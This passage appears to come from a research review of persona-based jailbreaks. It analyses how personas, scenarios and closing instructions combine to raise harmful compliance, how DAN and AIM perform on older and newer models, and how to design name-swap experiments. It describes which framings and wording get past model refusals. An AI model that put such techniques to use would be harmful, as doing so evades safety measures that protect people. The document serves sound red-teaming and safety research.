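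The main figures are averages across three open models (Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B), with equal weight for each benchmark and wrapper. Language models classified each reply as harmful compliance, refusal or neither.

| Parts of the wrapper present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
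| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The 13.9% baseline comes mostly from HarmBench, where the models gave harmful help on about 26% of plain requests, compared with about 2% on AdvBench.

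Used alone, the persona adds 3.7 percentage points, the scenario 5.4 and the closing instructions 12.5. If these effects were additive, the complete wrapper would reach 35.5%. It reaches 80.2%, so most of the effect comes from the parts acting together.

The persona's effect depends heavily on which other parts of the prompt are present. It adds 3.7 points to a bare request, 24.5 when the closing instructions are present, 31.2 when the scenario is present and 14.4 when both are. A simple explanation is that the models refuse plain requests with some margin, and one part reduces that margin but rarely eliminates it. When another part is already present, many requests are close to succeeding, and adding the persona is enough to make a lot of them succeed. When both other parts are present, most requests already succeed, so there are fewer left for the persona to affect. The same rise and fall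 would follow from the mixture argument, in which evidence about the speaker matters most when the speaker is in doubt, so the pattern doesn't favour either view.

Because the effects overlap, there is no single correct share for each part. One fair method is to add the parts in each of the six possible orders and average what each contributes. The persona comes first in two orders, second in two and last in two, so its average is

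(3.7 + 3.7 + 31.2 + 24.5 + 14.4 + 14.4) / 6 = 15.3 points.

The same calculation gives 23.6 points for the scenario and 27.4 for the closing instructions. With the character's share, these add up to the full rise of 66.3 points. Chowdhury and colleagues don't report these shares, but the published figures are enough to calculate them. On this measure, the text around the character accounts for about three quarters of the rise, and the character accounts for the rest.

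The parts of the prompt also affect replies differently. The refusal rate is almost the same for persona with scenario (23.6%) and scenario with closing instructions (23.7%), but harmful compliance is 50.5% for the first pair and 65.8% for the second. With only the persona and scenario, about a quarter of replies neither refused nor gave usable help. A character in a scene can stop a model from refusing without producing a useful answer, and instructions about the task and format seem to supply much of what is missing.

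### How firm the persona effect is

Chowdhury and colleagues later added a fourth model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and re-estimated the effects. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 points (95% interval 10.8 to 14.0). Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7.

Those intervals cover only the choice of requests, not mistakes by the judge, which marked 9,302 of the 58,496 judgments as uncertain. Nobody has checked a representative sample by hand. The researchers therefore considered the case where every uncertain or "other" label was wrong in the most unfavourable direction. The persona effect could then lie anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points. The two larger effects would stay positive, at least 9.9 points for the scenario and 17.9 for the closing instructions.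 Errors this lopsided are unlikely, but the persona result depends more on the judge than the other two do.

The effect of adding the persona to the other two parts also varies between models. The researchers measured this effect for each model in a separate part of the study by rerunning two of the wrappers on 258 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Military wrapper, no persona | Military wrapper, with persona | Red-team wrapper, no persona | Red-team wrapper, with persona |
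|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 89.9% | 71.7% | 82.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.9% | 79.5% | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.3% | 86.8% | 92.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.0% | 82.6% | 96.9% | 90.7% |

The persona raised harmful compliance in three of the eight comparisons and lowered it in five, including all four with the Qwen models. These runs used a different judge and only one benchmark, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages. Several rates were already above 90% without the persona, which left little room for a rise but doesn't explain a fall of ten or twelve points. The replies also stopped at 256 tokens, and a model playing a colonel may use more of them on the performance, leaving fewer for the harmful answer. Whatever the cause, a persona doesn't always help the attacker, even when it helps on average.

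The clearest sign that small changes in instructions matter comes from a test without any persona. Chowdhury and colleagues gave Llama pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the scene had the model carry out an activity or analyse it. Llama refused every sampled request when the scene had it carry out the activity, but gave harmful help on 53% to 81% of them when the scene had it analyse the activity, depending on the exact wording. The sample was only 32 requests.

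### Where the harm signal weakens

Chowdhury and colleagues also investigated what role play changes inside the models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers averaged these numbers over the harmful requests and over their benign twins, then subtracted one average from the other. Since each harmful request shares its topic and form with its twin, the difference is a rough measure of how the model represents harmfulness.

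They measured this difference in two places. One was the text of the request. The other was the short, fixed sequence of tokens that introduces the assistant's reply, which is the last thing the model reads before it starts to write. They then compared the difference with the wrapper present, d, to the difference for the plain request, r:

score = (d · r) / (r · r).

A score of 1 means the harm signal is as strong along its original direction as it was without the wrapper, and a score near 0 means almost none of it remains in that direction.

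In the later layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, AdvBench requests that the models no longer refused scored between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. Requests that the models still refused despite the wrapper scored 0.26 to 0.30 there. HarmBench showed the same pattern with somewhat higher scores. The models therefore still represented the request as harmful, but that signal was much weaker where the reply began. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation".

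The signal both shrank and changed direction. In Llama on AdvBench, the difference at the start of the reply was about 29% of its original length, and its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.47 (1 would mean the same direction). Multiplying the two gives about 0.13, close to the reported score of 0.14.

The researchers edited the signal to test whether it affects behaviour. When they added the missing difference back at the start of the reply, the models refused again, in up to 100% of the affected requests for several models and wrappers. When they removed the signal from plain harmful requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. They built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the exact percentages are optimistic. Later tests used fixed settings on a set of 258 requests, though most of these had already been used in earlier stages of the work. In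 Llama, replacing the output of three small components with their output from a run without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56 points.

Replacing the persona with equivalents changed harmful compliance by between −2.3 and +1.2 points. This is weak support for the view that the character is incidental, because the persona had added only about ten points in that setting, so there was little effect to undo. Chowdhury and colleagues also say the result doesn't make the persona irrelevant to behaviour.

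Several features of the design limit what the internal finding can explain. These models process text from left to right, so closing instructions that come after the request can't change how the model represents it. Part of the contrast between the two places therefore comes from the architecture. In most models, the plain requests also came with a standard system prompt that the wrapped ones lacked, although Gemma, which accepts no system prompt, showed the same pattern. Shifting the models' internal state towards its average without the scenario raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so these edits don't isolate a harm signal.

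The finding fits more than one account of role play. The theory of competing objectives predicts that many instructions about format would have their effect at the start of the reply. The start of the reply also establishes who is speaking. If refusal is mainly a trait of the Assistant character, a change of speaker there could weaken the link between noticing harm and refusing.

### The characters in the study

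The four personas were a senior threat analyst writing for an academic audience, a colonel in military intelligence, an operator in a red-team exercise and a historian of security breaches. All are human professionals with a plausible reason to discuss dangerous subjects, and none is a known individual from fiction or history. So the factorial study shows that a character can matter even when it isn't a rogue AI, but the study doesn't compare familiar characters with unfamiliar ones.

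The personas weren't completely unfamiliar either, since a model has read many documents by and about intelligence officers and may draw on them when told to write as one. The 14.4 points the persona adds could come from that knowledge, from the added text acting as a further instruction, or from both. One way to find out would be to replace the colonel with an invented profession described at the same length. For rogue AIs, the more direct experiment is to change only the character's name, as Yu and colleagues did.

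The result also depends on how the researchers divided the prompts. In a DAN-type prompt, the claim that the AI has no rules is part of the character's description, but in at least two of these four wrappers, the text that sets ordinary rules aside is in the closing instructions. If that text had been in the persona part, more of the effect would probably have been attributed to the persona. The persona part also includes the assignment, which is arguably an instruction. The figures therefore reliably show the effect of adding or removing particular blocks of text, but are less reliable about "character" and "instructions" as general categories.

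Even so, the study rules out the extreme view that the character adds nothing. Closing instructions alone produced harmful compliance of 26.4%, and adding a persona nearly doubled it. The instructions and the scene still account for most of the effect in this setting.

### Removing the character in two languages

The factorial study used small, open models. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a less complete test on four larger commercial systems: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen-Max. Their prompt combined a setting and character, harmless questions placed around the harmful one, a demand for arguments on both sides, and a required polite opening. They removed one component at a time and kept the others. Each version ran 25 times on 32 questions in both Chinese and English, producing 38,400 replies in total. Two bilingual researchers labelled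 every reply, and a third settled disagreements. A reply counted as a success only if it contained concrete unsafe content.

| Model | Language | Full prompt | Without setting and character | Without the two-sided format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 39% | 29% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | English | 32% | 9% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | 85% | 61% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | English | 69% | 42% | 24% |
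| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Chinese | 77% | 94% | 34% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | English | 79% | 56% | 48% |
| Qwen-Max | Chinese | 89% | 64% | 29% |
| Qwen-Max | English | 80% | 53% | 29% |

Averaged over the eight rows, removing the two-sided format lowered success by about 39 points, removing the setting and character by about 18, removing the required opening by 9, and removing the surrounding harmless questions by 3. The format of the answer therefore mattered most, as the instruction view predicts, though GPT-4o in English depended more on the setting and character.

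This test can't separate the effect of the character from that of the scene, because Huang and colleagues removed both together. It is also unclear whether the model always had a character to play. Huang and colleagues describe the component as giving the model a role, but the one complete prompt they print introduces the people asking the question and gives the model no role. Some of the 18 points may therefore come from a user's cover story.

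Two results in Chinese go against the general pattern. Removing the required opening raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 39% to 56%, so an instruction meant to help the attack seems to have made the model more careful. Removing the setting and character raised the success rate on Gemini-1.5-Pro from 77% to 94%. Four of the 32 questions account for about 12 of those 17 points. On these four, Gemini almost never gave unsafe answers to the full prompt but did so in at least 92% of attempts without the setting and character, so the framing seems to have made the model more careful there. Huang and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training in Chinese responds differently to elaborate framing, but they didn't test this.

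## The case that a notorious character is easier to refuse

The training data that lets a model imitate a famous villain also identifies him as a villain. If post-training teaches the model that requests made through such characters tend to be harmful, his name will signal likely harm, and the model will refuse those requests more often than requests made through an unknown character.

Developers have an obvious reason to include famous jailbreak prompts among the examples they use to train refusals. They seldom publish those examples, so the evidence that they do this is indirect. The clearest evidence is that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused harmless arithmetic questions when Shen and colleagues attached a known jailbreak prompt to them.

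### How fame could help and hurt

One more number adds this idea to the mixture formula. Let q be the probability that the model treats the character's name as a sign of a jailbreak and refuses for that reason. With the invented figures used earlier,

harmful compliance = (1 − q) × (0.02 + 0.78w),

where w is the weight of the unrestricted AI. A known name raises w, because the model knows how the character talks, but it may raise q as well. An invented name leaves q at zero.

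With a thin description, the name would have to trigger a refusal about 85% of the time to cancel the 21 points it gained earlier. With a full description, where it gained less than 4 points, about 4% is enough. The same name could therefore help a short prompt and hurt a long one. DAN-type prompts have long descriptions, so a famous name would help them little and could hurt them a lot.

A model may also refuse because it recognises the wording of a prompt rather than the character in it. The GPT-3.5 safeguard seems to have depended on wording. That is evidence that known prompts become easier to refuse, which is a narrower claim than that notorious characters do. If the character itself triggers refusals, they should persist when someone writes a new prompt around him.

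### Villains, suggestive names and ordinary names

The main evidence for this view comes from *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues, 2023). The version published in 2026 includes tests on newer models.

In informal first trials, they asked a model to behave as real people known for evil, such as Adolf Hitler and the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar. The model still refused, and they say it easily identified the prompts as unethical. When they asked it to behave as "Cipher" with no other details, its replies about hacking improved. They believe the model associates such a name with particular traits.

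This part of the study is weak. Collu and colleagues give no counts for these trials, don't name the model and say that the effect of such names was unreliable. In their later tests, the models refused almost every request when there was no character, so a failure with Hitler may mean only that his name didn't help. To show that the name made refusal more likely, they would have needed a prompt that worked with an unknown character and stopped working when the character was changed to Hitler. Hitler and Escobar are also human, and a model might react differently to a rogue AI from a film.

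The quantitative part of Collu and colleagues' study compares names. They took 40 harmful requests from Shen and colleagues' question set, ten each about physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. They gave these requests to GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.5-flash, first with no character and then with a character identified only by name. Some names were ordinary, and the others came from a model they had asked to create villains.

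They sorted the replies into refusals, answers with a warning or disclaimer, and answers with neither. The table leaves out the answers with a warning or disclaimer, which make up the rest of each set of 40 replies.

| Character | GPT-3.5-turbo, full answer | GPT-3.5-turbo, refusal | Gemini-1.5-flash, full answer | Gemini-1.5-flash, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39 | 0 | 40 |
| James Smith | 0 | 35 | 2 | 26 |
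| Jasmine Sinclair | 0 | 36 | 1 | 27 |
| Conrad von Steinhardt | 10 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| Marcus Blackwood | 17 | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Dr. Cynthia Harrington | 1 | 36 | 19 | 12 |
| Harper McAllister | 1 | 38 | 11 | 9 |

The first two names appear to be the ordinary ones, and the other four match the four villains the researchers created. If so, GPT-3.5-turbo fully answered none of the 80 requests made with ordinary names, and Gemini fully answered 3 of 80. With the villains' names, GPT-3.5-turbo fully answered 29 of 160 requests and Gemini 53 of 160. Merely having a character to play also mattered for Gemini, which refused all 40 requests without one but only 26 of 40 as James Smith.

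None of the villains was famous, so there was no known story about them for the model to use, but their names could still suggest a kind of person. The table therefore supports part of the prior-knowledge view, because a bare name can bring associations with it. It supports the notoriety view only when combined with the informal trials, which weakly suggest that a name helps a jailbreak if it sounds like a villain's but not if it identifies a particular villain.

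The effect also varies by model and character. Harper McAllister got one full answer from GPT-3.5-turbo and eleven from Gemini, while Dr. Cynthia Harrington got one and nineteen. Collu and colleagues suggest that the title "Dr." made Harrington seem trustworthy. If so, a respectable name helped more than a sinister one. Each figure is based on only 40 requests. The researchers' GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with their own scores on 97% of 100 sampled replies, but they describe this check for their later automated runs, so the reliability of the scores in the table is less clear.

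Some refusals depended more on the request than on the character. On GPT-3.5-turbo, no name was enough to produce hate speech, though names alone produced answers about physical harm, malware and fraud. Collu and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups trigger refusals directly. They also saw models drop a role when the user made an openly harmful request. The same may have happened with Hitler and Escobar, regardless of how their names affected the model.

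Invented characters did much better when the researchers added a full biography. Including answers that came with warnings, these characters got information on 38 of the 40 requests from GPT-3.5-turbo and on all 40 from Gemini. Those conversations differed from the name-only tests in other ways, so the biography may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a character doesn't need to be famous to get past refusals, as the instruction view also predicts.

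### DAN on later models

DAN is the most notorious jailbreak character, so his success rate on later models is an obvious test. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes a DAN prompt and AIM, a 2023 persona prompt whose character is an amoral chatbot created by Machiavelli. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded.

| Model | DAN | AIM |
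|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3 | 30.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With repeated attempts, DAN's success rate rose to 33% on GPT-3.5 and 95% on Vicuna, but only to 1% on Claude Sonnet 4, and it stayed at zero on GPT-4o.

In 2023, Shen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.685 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the widely shared jailbreak prompts, and Wei and colleagues found that AIM succeeded on 75% of their requests to GPT-4. The fall since then is large, but the models, requests and judges all differ, and the average from Shen and colleagues includes questions that needed no jailbreak. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, still complies with both prompts more than half the time, close to the 0.656 average that Shen and colleagues measured. The prompts therefore still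 seem to work on a model from their own period, so most of the decline probably comes from changes in the models.

*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) also found DAN ineffective against OpenAI's models. The paper used DAN as a baseline on seven models from OpenAI and Google, with twelve harmful tasks that every model refused when asked directly. DAN succeeded in 9.5% of attempts overall. It never worked on the four OpenAI models, which included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, but it worked on three of the twelve tasks (25%) with each of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test is very small, and most of the researchers work for a security company that was promoting a stronger attack, so they had no reason to make DAN as effective as possible.

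Two results from 2025 give less support to the idea that DAN is obsolete. In *ForgeDAN* (2025), hand-written DAN prompts succeeded 40.96% of the time on a model with 13 billion parameters, though this was one of their better results. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed annotated jailbreak conversations and found that DAN had a success rate of 31.8%, the highest of any composite technique in the collection, after excluding one task with an unusually high success rate. The tasks included getting a model to reveal a secret word or its system prompt, which a model may guard less carefully than instructions for causing harm.

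A jailbreak prompt's success rate on a given model can also change with the system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only an ordinary system prompt that gave the model a personality, such as a conscientious one. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. Another attack's rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under the personality that lowered it most. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than it was with no system prompt. They didn't use a plain DAN prompt, but their results are a reason not to treat a success rate of zero as a fixed property of a model.

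### Recognition or general robustness

The DAN prompt may have become less effective because models learned to recognise the character, or because they became better at refusing harmful requests whatever persona the prompt uses. Either change would produce the low numbers for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. To tell them apart, researchers would need to write a new prompt with the same parts as a known one (a name, an escape story, orders and an output format) and test both on an older and a newer model.

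| Model | Known prompt | Fresh prompt with the same parts |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | Often succeeds | Often succeeds |
| Newer model that recognises the known prompt | Rarely succeeds | Often succeeds |
| Newer model that is more robust in general | Rarely succeeds | Rarely succeeds |

If the known prompt did worse, researchers would still need to find out which part of it the model recognised. Yu and colleagues' test partly addresses this by changing only the character's name. Testing harmless requests would also help. If a model refuses to do arithmetic because the prompt uses the DAN character, it has recognised something about the prompt, since the request itself gives no reason to refuse. A model that has become more robust to harmful requests should still do the arithmetic.

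General robustness explains at least some of the decline. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested recent models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as prompts that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Neither a random search nor an expert-guided search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both searches covered far more than famous characters, so recognising DAN can't explain this result. The same tests found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so robustness depends heavily on the developer.

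In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tried 70 known jailbreaks, including DAN and AIM, on 15 open models with 1,239 harmful requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most resistant, and the jailbreaks succeeded against it 9% of the time on average. Many of these prompts have no character and only disguise or encode the request, so its resistance also looks like general robustness.

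AIM was among the three most effective prompts on average across the 15 models, which counts against the recognition view. AIM had been public since 2023 and most of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so their developers had plenty of time to train them against it. But the models gave harmful answers to about 44% of the requests with no jailbreak, so AIM's high average partly reflects how willing they already were.

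On the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the prompt with the best average across all models succeeded only 6% of the time, but an automated method that learned which of the 70 prompts to use reached 49%. This model therefore resisted some well-known prompts much better than others. Training against particular prompts could explain this, although Shukla and colleagues don't test that and all 70 prompts were public.

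Llama 2 and Llama 3 complicate the recognition view further. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 resisted DAN far better than Llama 3 did. But Meta's pretraining text for Llama 2 ended in September 2022, three months before DAN appeared, so its refusals couldn't have come from pretraining text about him. Post-training came later and could have included DAN prompts, or Llama 2 could have been more cautious about all role-play requests. It wasn't robust to every attack, since another method in the paper, DSN, succeeded on it 85.7% of the time.

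The best hint of recognition comes from two studies of GPT-4.1 mini. DAN failed on all twelve tasks that Alobaid and colleagues gave the model. Collu and colleagues got harmful answers from it on all 40 of their requests by using invented characters with full biographies. The model was therefore still vulnerable to some persona jailbreaks, so DAN's failure needs a more specific explanation. One possible explanation is that the model recognized DAN. But the biography tests allowed 20 attempts per request and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked, while the DAN prompt was a single message. The invented characters also came with different instructions, so the comparison doesn't meet the requirement that the two prompts have the same parts.

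### Whether recognition is a kind of prior knowledge

Supporters of the prior-knowledge view can accept all of this evidence and still argue that prior knowledge affects refusals. A model can treat Hitler's name as a warning only if it knows who he was, and it learned that mostly in pretraining. On this reply, the two sides disagree about whether such knowledge weakens or strengthens refusals, but agree that it is the source of the effect. An effect in either direction would be hard to explain if only the instructions mattered, because changing the name should then change nothing.

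The reply is stronger for Hitler than for DAN. Pretraining may teach a model that Hitler was evil, and post-training may teach it to refuse evil requests, so it could refuse a Hitler jailbreak without having seen one. Its refusal of DAN may come entirely from post-training examples that contain DAN prompts. A model could learn to refuse those without having read any articles about DAN, and the relevant knowledge would then come from a developer's safety data.

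The models that Tice and colleagues released could help separate these sources. If a name like HAL works as a warning because of what a model read in pretraining, the model pretrained on ordinary web text should refuse a HAL prompt more often than the one pretrained on almost nothing about rogue AIs. The simple view that prior knowledge weakens refusals predicts the opposite.

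## What happens when only the character's name is changed

The most direct way to test the three views is to change the character's name in a persona jailbreak and leave every other word the same. It is difficult to change a name without changing something else.

### What a fair test holds fixed

The two prompts should be about the same length. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a modest but statistically significant correlation (0.21) between the length of a jailbreak prompt and its success rate on ChatGPT, though Shen and colleagues had found a weaker one that was not significant. If a researcher described HAL 9000 in one line and an invented AI in a paragraph, the prompt with the invented AI might succeed more often just because it was longer.

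The two prompts should use the same orders not to refuse and the same output format, since text of this kind had more effect than the character in the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues. Both characters should also be AIs. If an invented smuggler replaced HAL, either the new name or the new type of character could explain a difference in refusals.

The prompts should also make both characters equally wicked. In March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*, 2023) gave ChatGPT ninety personas and asked it for offensive remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. It complied with 13% of these requests with no persona, 86% when playing one of fifteen real dictators, and 96% when playing an unnamed "bad person". Its remarks as the bad person were also more toxic, scoring 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.40 for the dictators. Saying that the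 character was bad had more effect than naming a notorious tyrant, probably because a dictator's name leaves the model to decide how he would talk about, say, a profession. This is an old model and offensive remarks are not instructions for crimes, but a test that described only one character as evil would mostly measure the effect of that description.

An invented name can also suggest what a character is like. Collu and colleagues found that an invented villain's name could get full answers where "James Smith" got none. Researchers can easily choose a suggestive name by accident. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) used fixed rules to replace the names in text about Harry Potter with fictional ones that were meant to give nothing away. Harry became Alex Ryden and Hermione Granger became Vera Ashwood, but Lord Voldemort became Dark Emperor Mordax, which a model could guess is a villain's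 name without knowing the books.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) compared refusal rates across many personas and found that they differed even between personas that were worded differently but designed to be equivalent. Comparing one known name with one invented name is therefore not enough to show that prior knowledge of a character affects refusals, because the gap between them might be no larger than the gap between two invented names.

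The test should also include harmless requests and compare replies at the same point in the conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that at the start of a conversation, models playing a persona answered more harmful requests than models without a persona, but also refused more harmless requests. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests, until their refusal rate was close to that of models without a persona. If one name appeared in the first message and the other in the tenth, the comparison would partly measure this drift.

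### Four prompts and three predictions

A good design has four prompts, which combine a known or invented name with a brief or full description. The brief description might be one clause saying that the character is an AI, while the full one covers its history, habits and permissions. All four prompts use the same orders and output format.

Suppose the model gives harmful help on 10% of requests when the character has the invented name and a thin description, and on 30% when it has the same name and a full description. These and all the other figures in the table are made up.

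| Prompt | Prior knowledge weakens refusals | Only the instructions matter | Notoriety strengthens refusals | The known name has both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name, thin description | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Known name, thin description | 25% | 10% | 5% | 17% |
| Invented name, full description | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Known name, full description | 35% | 30% | 15% | 23% |

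The prior-knowledge figures follow from the mixture formula if the Assistant helps 2% of the time, the unrestricted AI helps 36%, and the known name multiplies the odds by seven. In the instructions column, only the description makes a difference. In the notoriety column, the known name makes the model refuse half the requests it would otherwise answer.

In the last column, the known name multiplies the odds by seven but also makes the model refuse a third of the requests it would otherwise have answered. Its rate is 7 points higher than the other name's with the thin description and 7 points lower with the full one, so both names average 20%. A researcher who reported only the averages would wrongly conclude that the name had no effect.

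Distinguishing the two views also requires comparing the gaps between the names themselves, because the gaps change by the same amount with the description under both views. In the prior-knowledge column, the known name's advantage shrinks from 15 points to 5, and in the notoriety column, its disadvantage grows from 5 points to 15. Both are ten-point shifts in the same direction.

Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the model learned about the character in pretraining or post-training. Answering that would still require the models that Tice and colleagues released.

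### How many requests the test needs

Small differences take a lot of requests to detect. In the prior-knowledge column, the known name raises harmful compliance from 30% to 35% when the description is full. The usual formula for the number of requests needed for each prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of harmful compliance for the two prompts. The 1.96 keeps the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting one that does. For 30% and 35%,

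n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 = 1,372.

The test therefore needs about 1,400 requests for each prompt, slightly more than the 1,239 that Shukla and colleagues used. With 40 requests per name, as in Collu and colleagues' table, a name would have to raise the rate from 30% to about 60% for researchers to expect to detect the effect. Repeating each request doesn't solve the problem. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, so five attempts at one request provide less information than single attempts at five different requests.

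Testing the thin description takes far fewer requests, since about 100 per prompt are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 25%. If the prior-knowledge view is right and the model isn't so resistant that thin prompts never work, a modest experiment with short descriptions should show the effect.

Researchers can also use fewer requests by sending the same ones to both prompts and counting only those on which the outcomes differ. Suppose the known name turns a refusal into harmful help on 10% of requests and does the opposite on 5%. The net gain is still five percentage points, but detecting it now takes only about 470 requests.

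The number of names may limit the comparison more than the number of requests does. In Collu and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the four invented villains between 1 and 17 full answers out of 40. Even if the true rates for names of the same kind vary less than that, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of at least 8 × √(2/m) points with m names of each kind, however many requests the researchers send. Detecting a five-point gap with 80% power requires a standard error under 1.8 points, and therefore about 40 names of each kind.

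There probably aren't 40 rogue AIs as famous as HAL 9000, so researchers could instead compare a few famous characters with many invented counterparts each and limit their conclusion to those few. That would show whether HAL differs from invented AIs like him, but not whether famous rogue AIs in general differ from invented ones.

### The closest published test

Yu and colleagues came closest to this experiment, on models from 2023. They collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites, leaving out those with negative votes, and wrote 161 requests that broke OpenAI's policies. The requests covered harmful instructions, hate speech, explicit content, misinformation, sensitive information and malware. To keep costs down, they tested the prompts with only a sample of the requests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, generating five replies for each combination of prompt and request.

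Two people labelled every reply as a detailed answer, a general answer, an uninformative answer or a refusal, and a third person settled disagreements. The study reports two measures. The "jailbreak success rate" is the share of replies that were not refusals, including uninformative answers. The other measure scores each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer, takes the highest score among the five replies to each request and averages these over the requests. It measures harmful compliance more closely, but it describes the worst case.

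Four prompts worked well on all three models. The most effective was the AIM prompt, which later appeared in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. In its story, the Renaissance political writer Niccolò Machiavelli, who stands for the user, talks with AIM, an amoral AI that the model has to play. To see why the prompt worked so well, Yu and colleagues changed one part at a time and kept the others the same.

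| Part of the prompt | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's name | Replaced with John or Jane | Little difference |
| Machiavelli's name | Replaced with John or Jane | Slightly larger loss |
| Statements that the AI is evil and unrestricted | Reduced to one mention | Moderate loss |
| Statements that the AI is evil and unrestricted | Removed | Success rate fell by almost half |
| Orders never to refuse | Shortened | Moderate loss |
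| Orders never to refuse | Removed | Success rate fell by almost half |
| Demand for detailed answers | Shortened or removed | Worst replies less harmful, refusals affected less |

The ablation fits the instruction view in that the names mattered least and the orders mattered a great deal. But the statements about the AI's character mattered about as much as the orders. The model had no prior knowledge of AIM, yet telling it that he was immoral roughly doubled the success rate, so the character did contribute something, through his description rather than his name.

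The name test is weaker evidence than it appears, because AIM was never a known character. When Yu and colleagues replaced that name with an ordinary human one, the model lost no prior knowledge. The same limitation applies to their observation that many DAN-type prompts differ only in the AI's name and perform about equally well, since most of those names were also invented.

Machiavelli is the only famous name in the prompt, and removing it made the jailbreak slightly less effective. Yu and colleagues suggest that his name hints at an indifference to morality. But he plays the user, not the character who answers the questions, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if the model itself had to speak as a famous villain. The prompt also describes AIM at length, which puts the test in the full-description row of the two-by-two design, where the prior-knowledge view also predicts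 a small difference. To tell the views apart, the researchers would have needed to remove the famous name from a prompt that said very little else.

The sample was also small. Yu and colleagues ran the ablation only on their 23 requests for misinformation. With five replies to each from each of three models, there were at most 345 replies for each version of the prompt. Even if those replies were independent, which they weren't, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, so it could easily have missed a five-point effect from a famous name. Misinformation was also one of the two kinds of request that the models most often answered in detail, so the result may not extend to requests that they resist more strongly.

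Repeating the ablation on newer models might not help, because AIM failed on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in the *CASCADE* tests, and changing the name can't lower a success rate that is already zero. A new test would need a starting prompt that succeeds some of the time.

### Hiding the names of famous characters

Researchers who study role play for entertainment have changed characters' names much more carefully than jailbreak researchers have. The role-play researchers want to know whether a model can play a character from a description or is relying on what it remembers of a famous book or film.

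In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced the name of the character being played with a neutral placeholder in two existing benchmarks of fictional characters, leaving the profile and dialogue unchanged. They put the real name back after the model replied so that the judge would not treat the two versions differently. On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters, a separate model trained for scoring rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply matched the character.

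| Model | Name shown | Name hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

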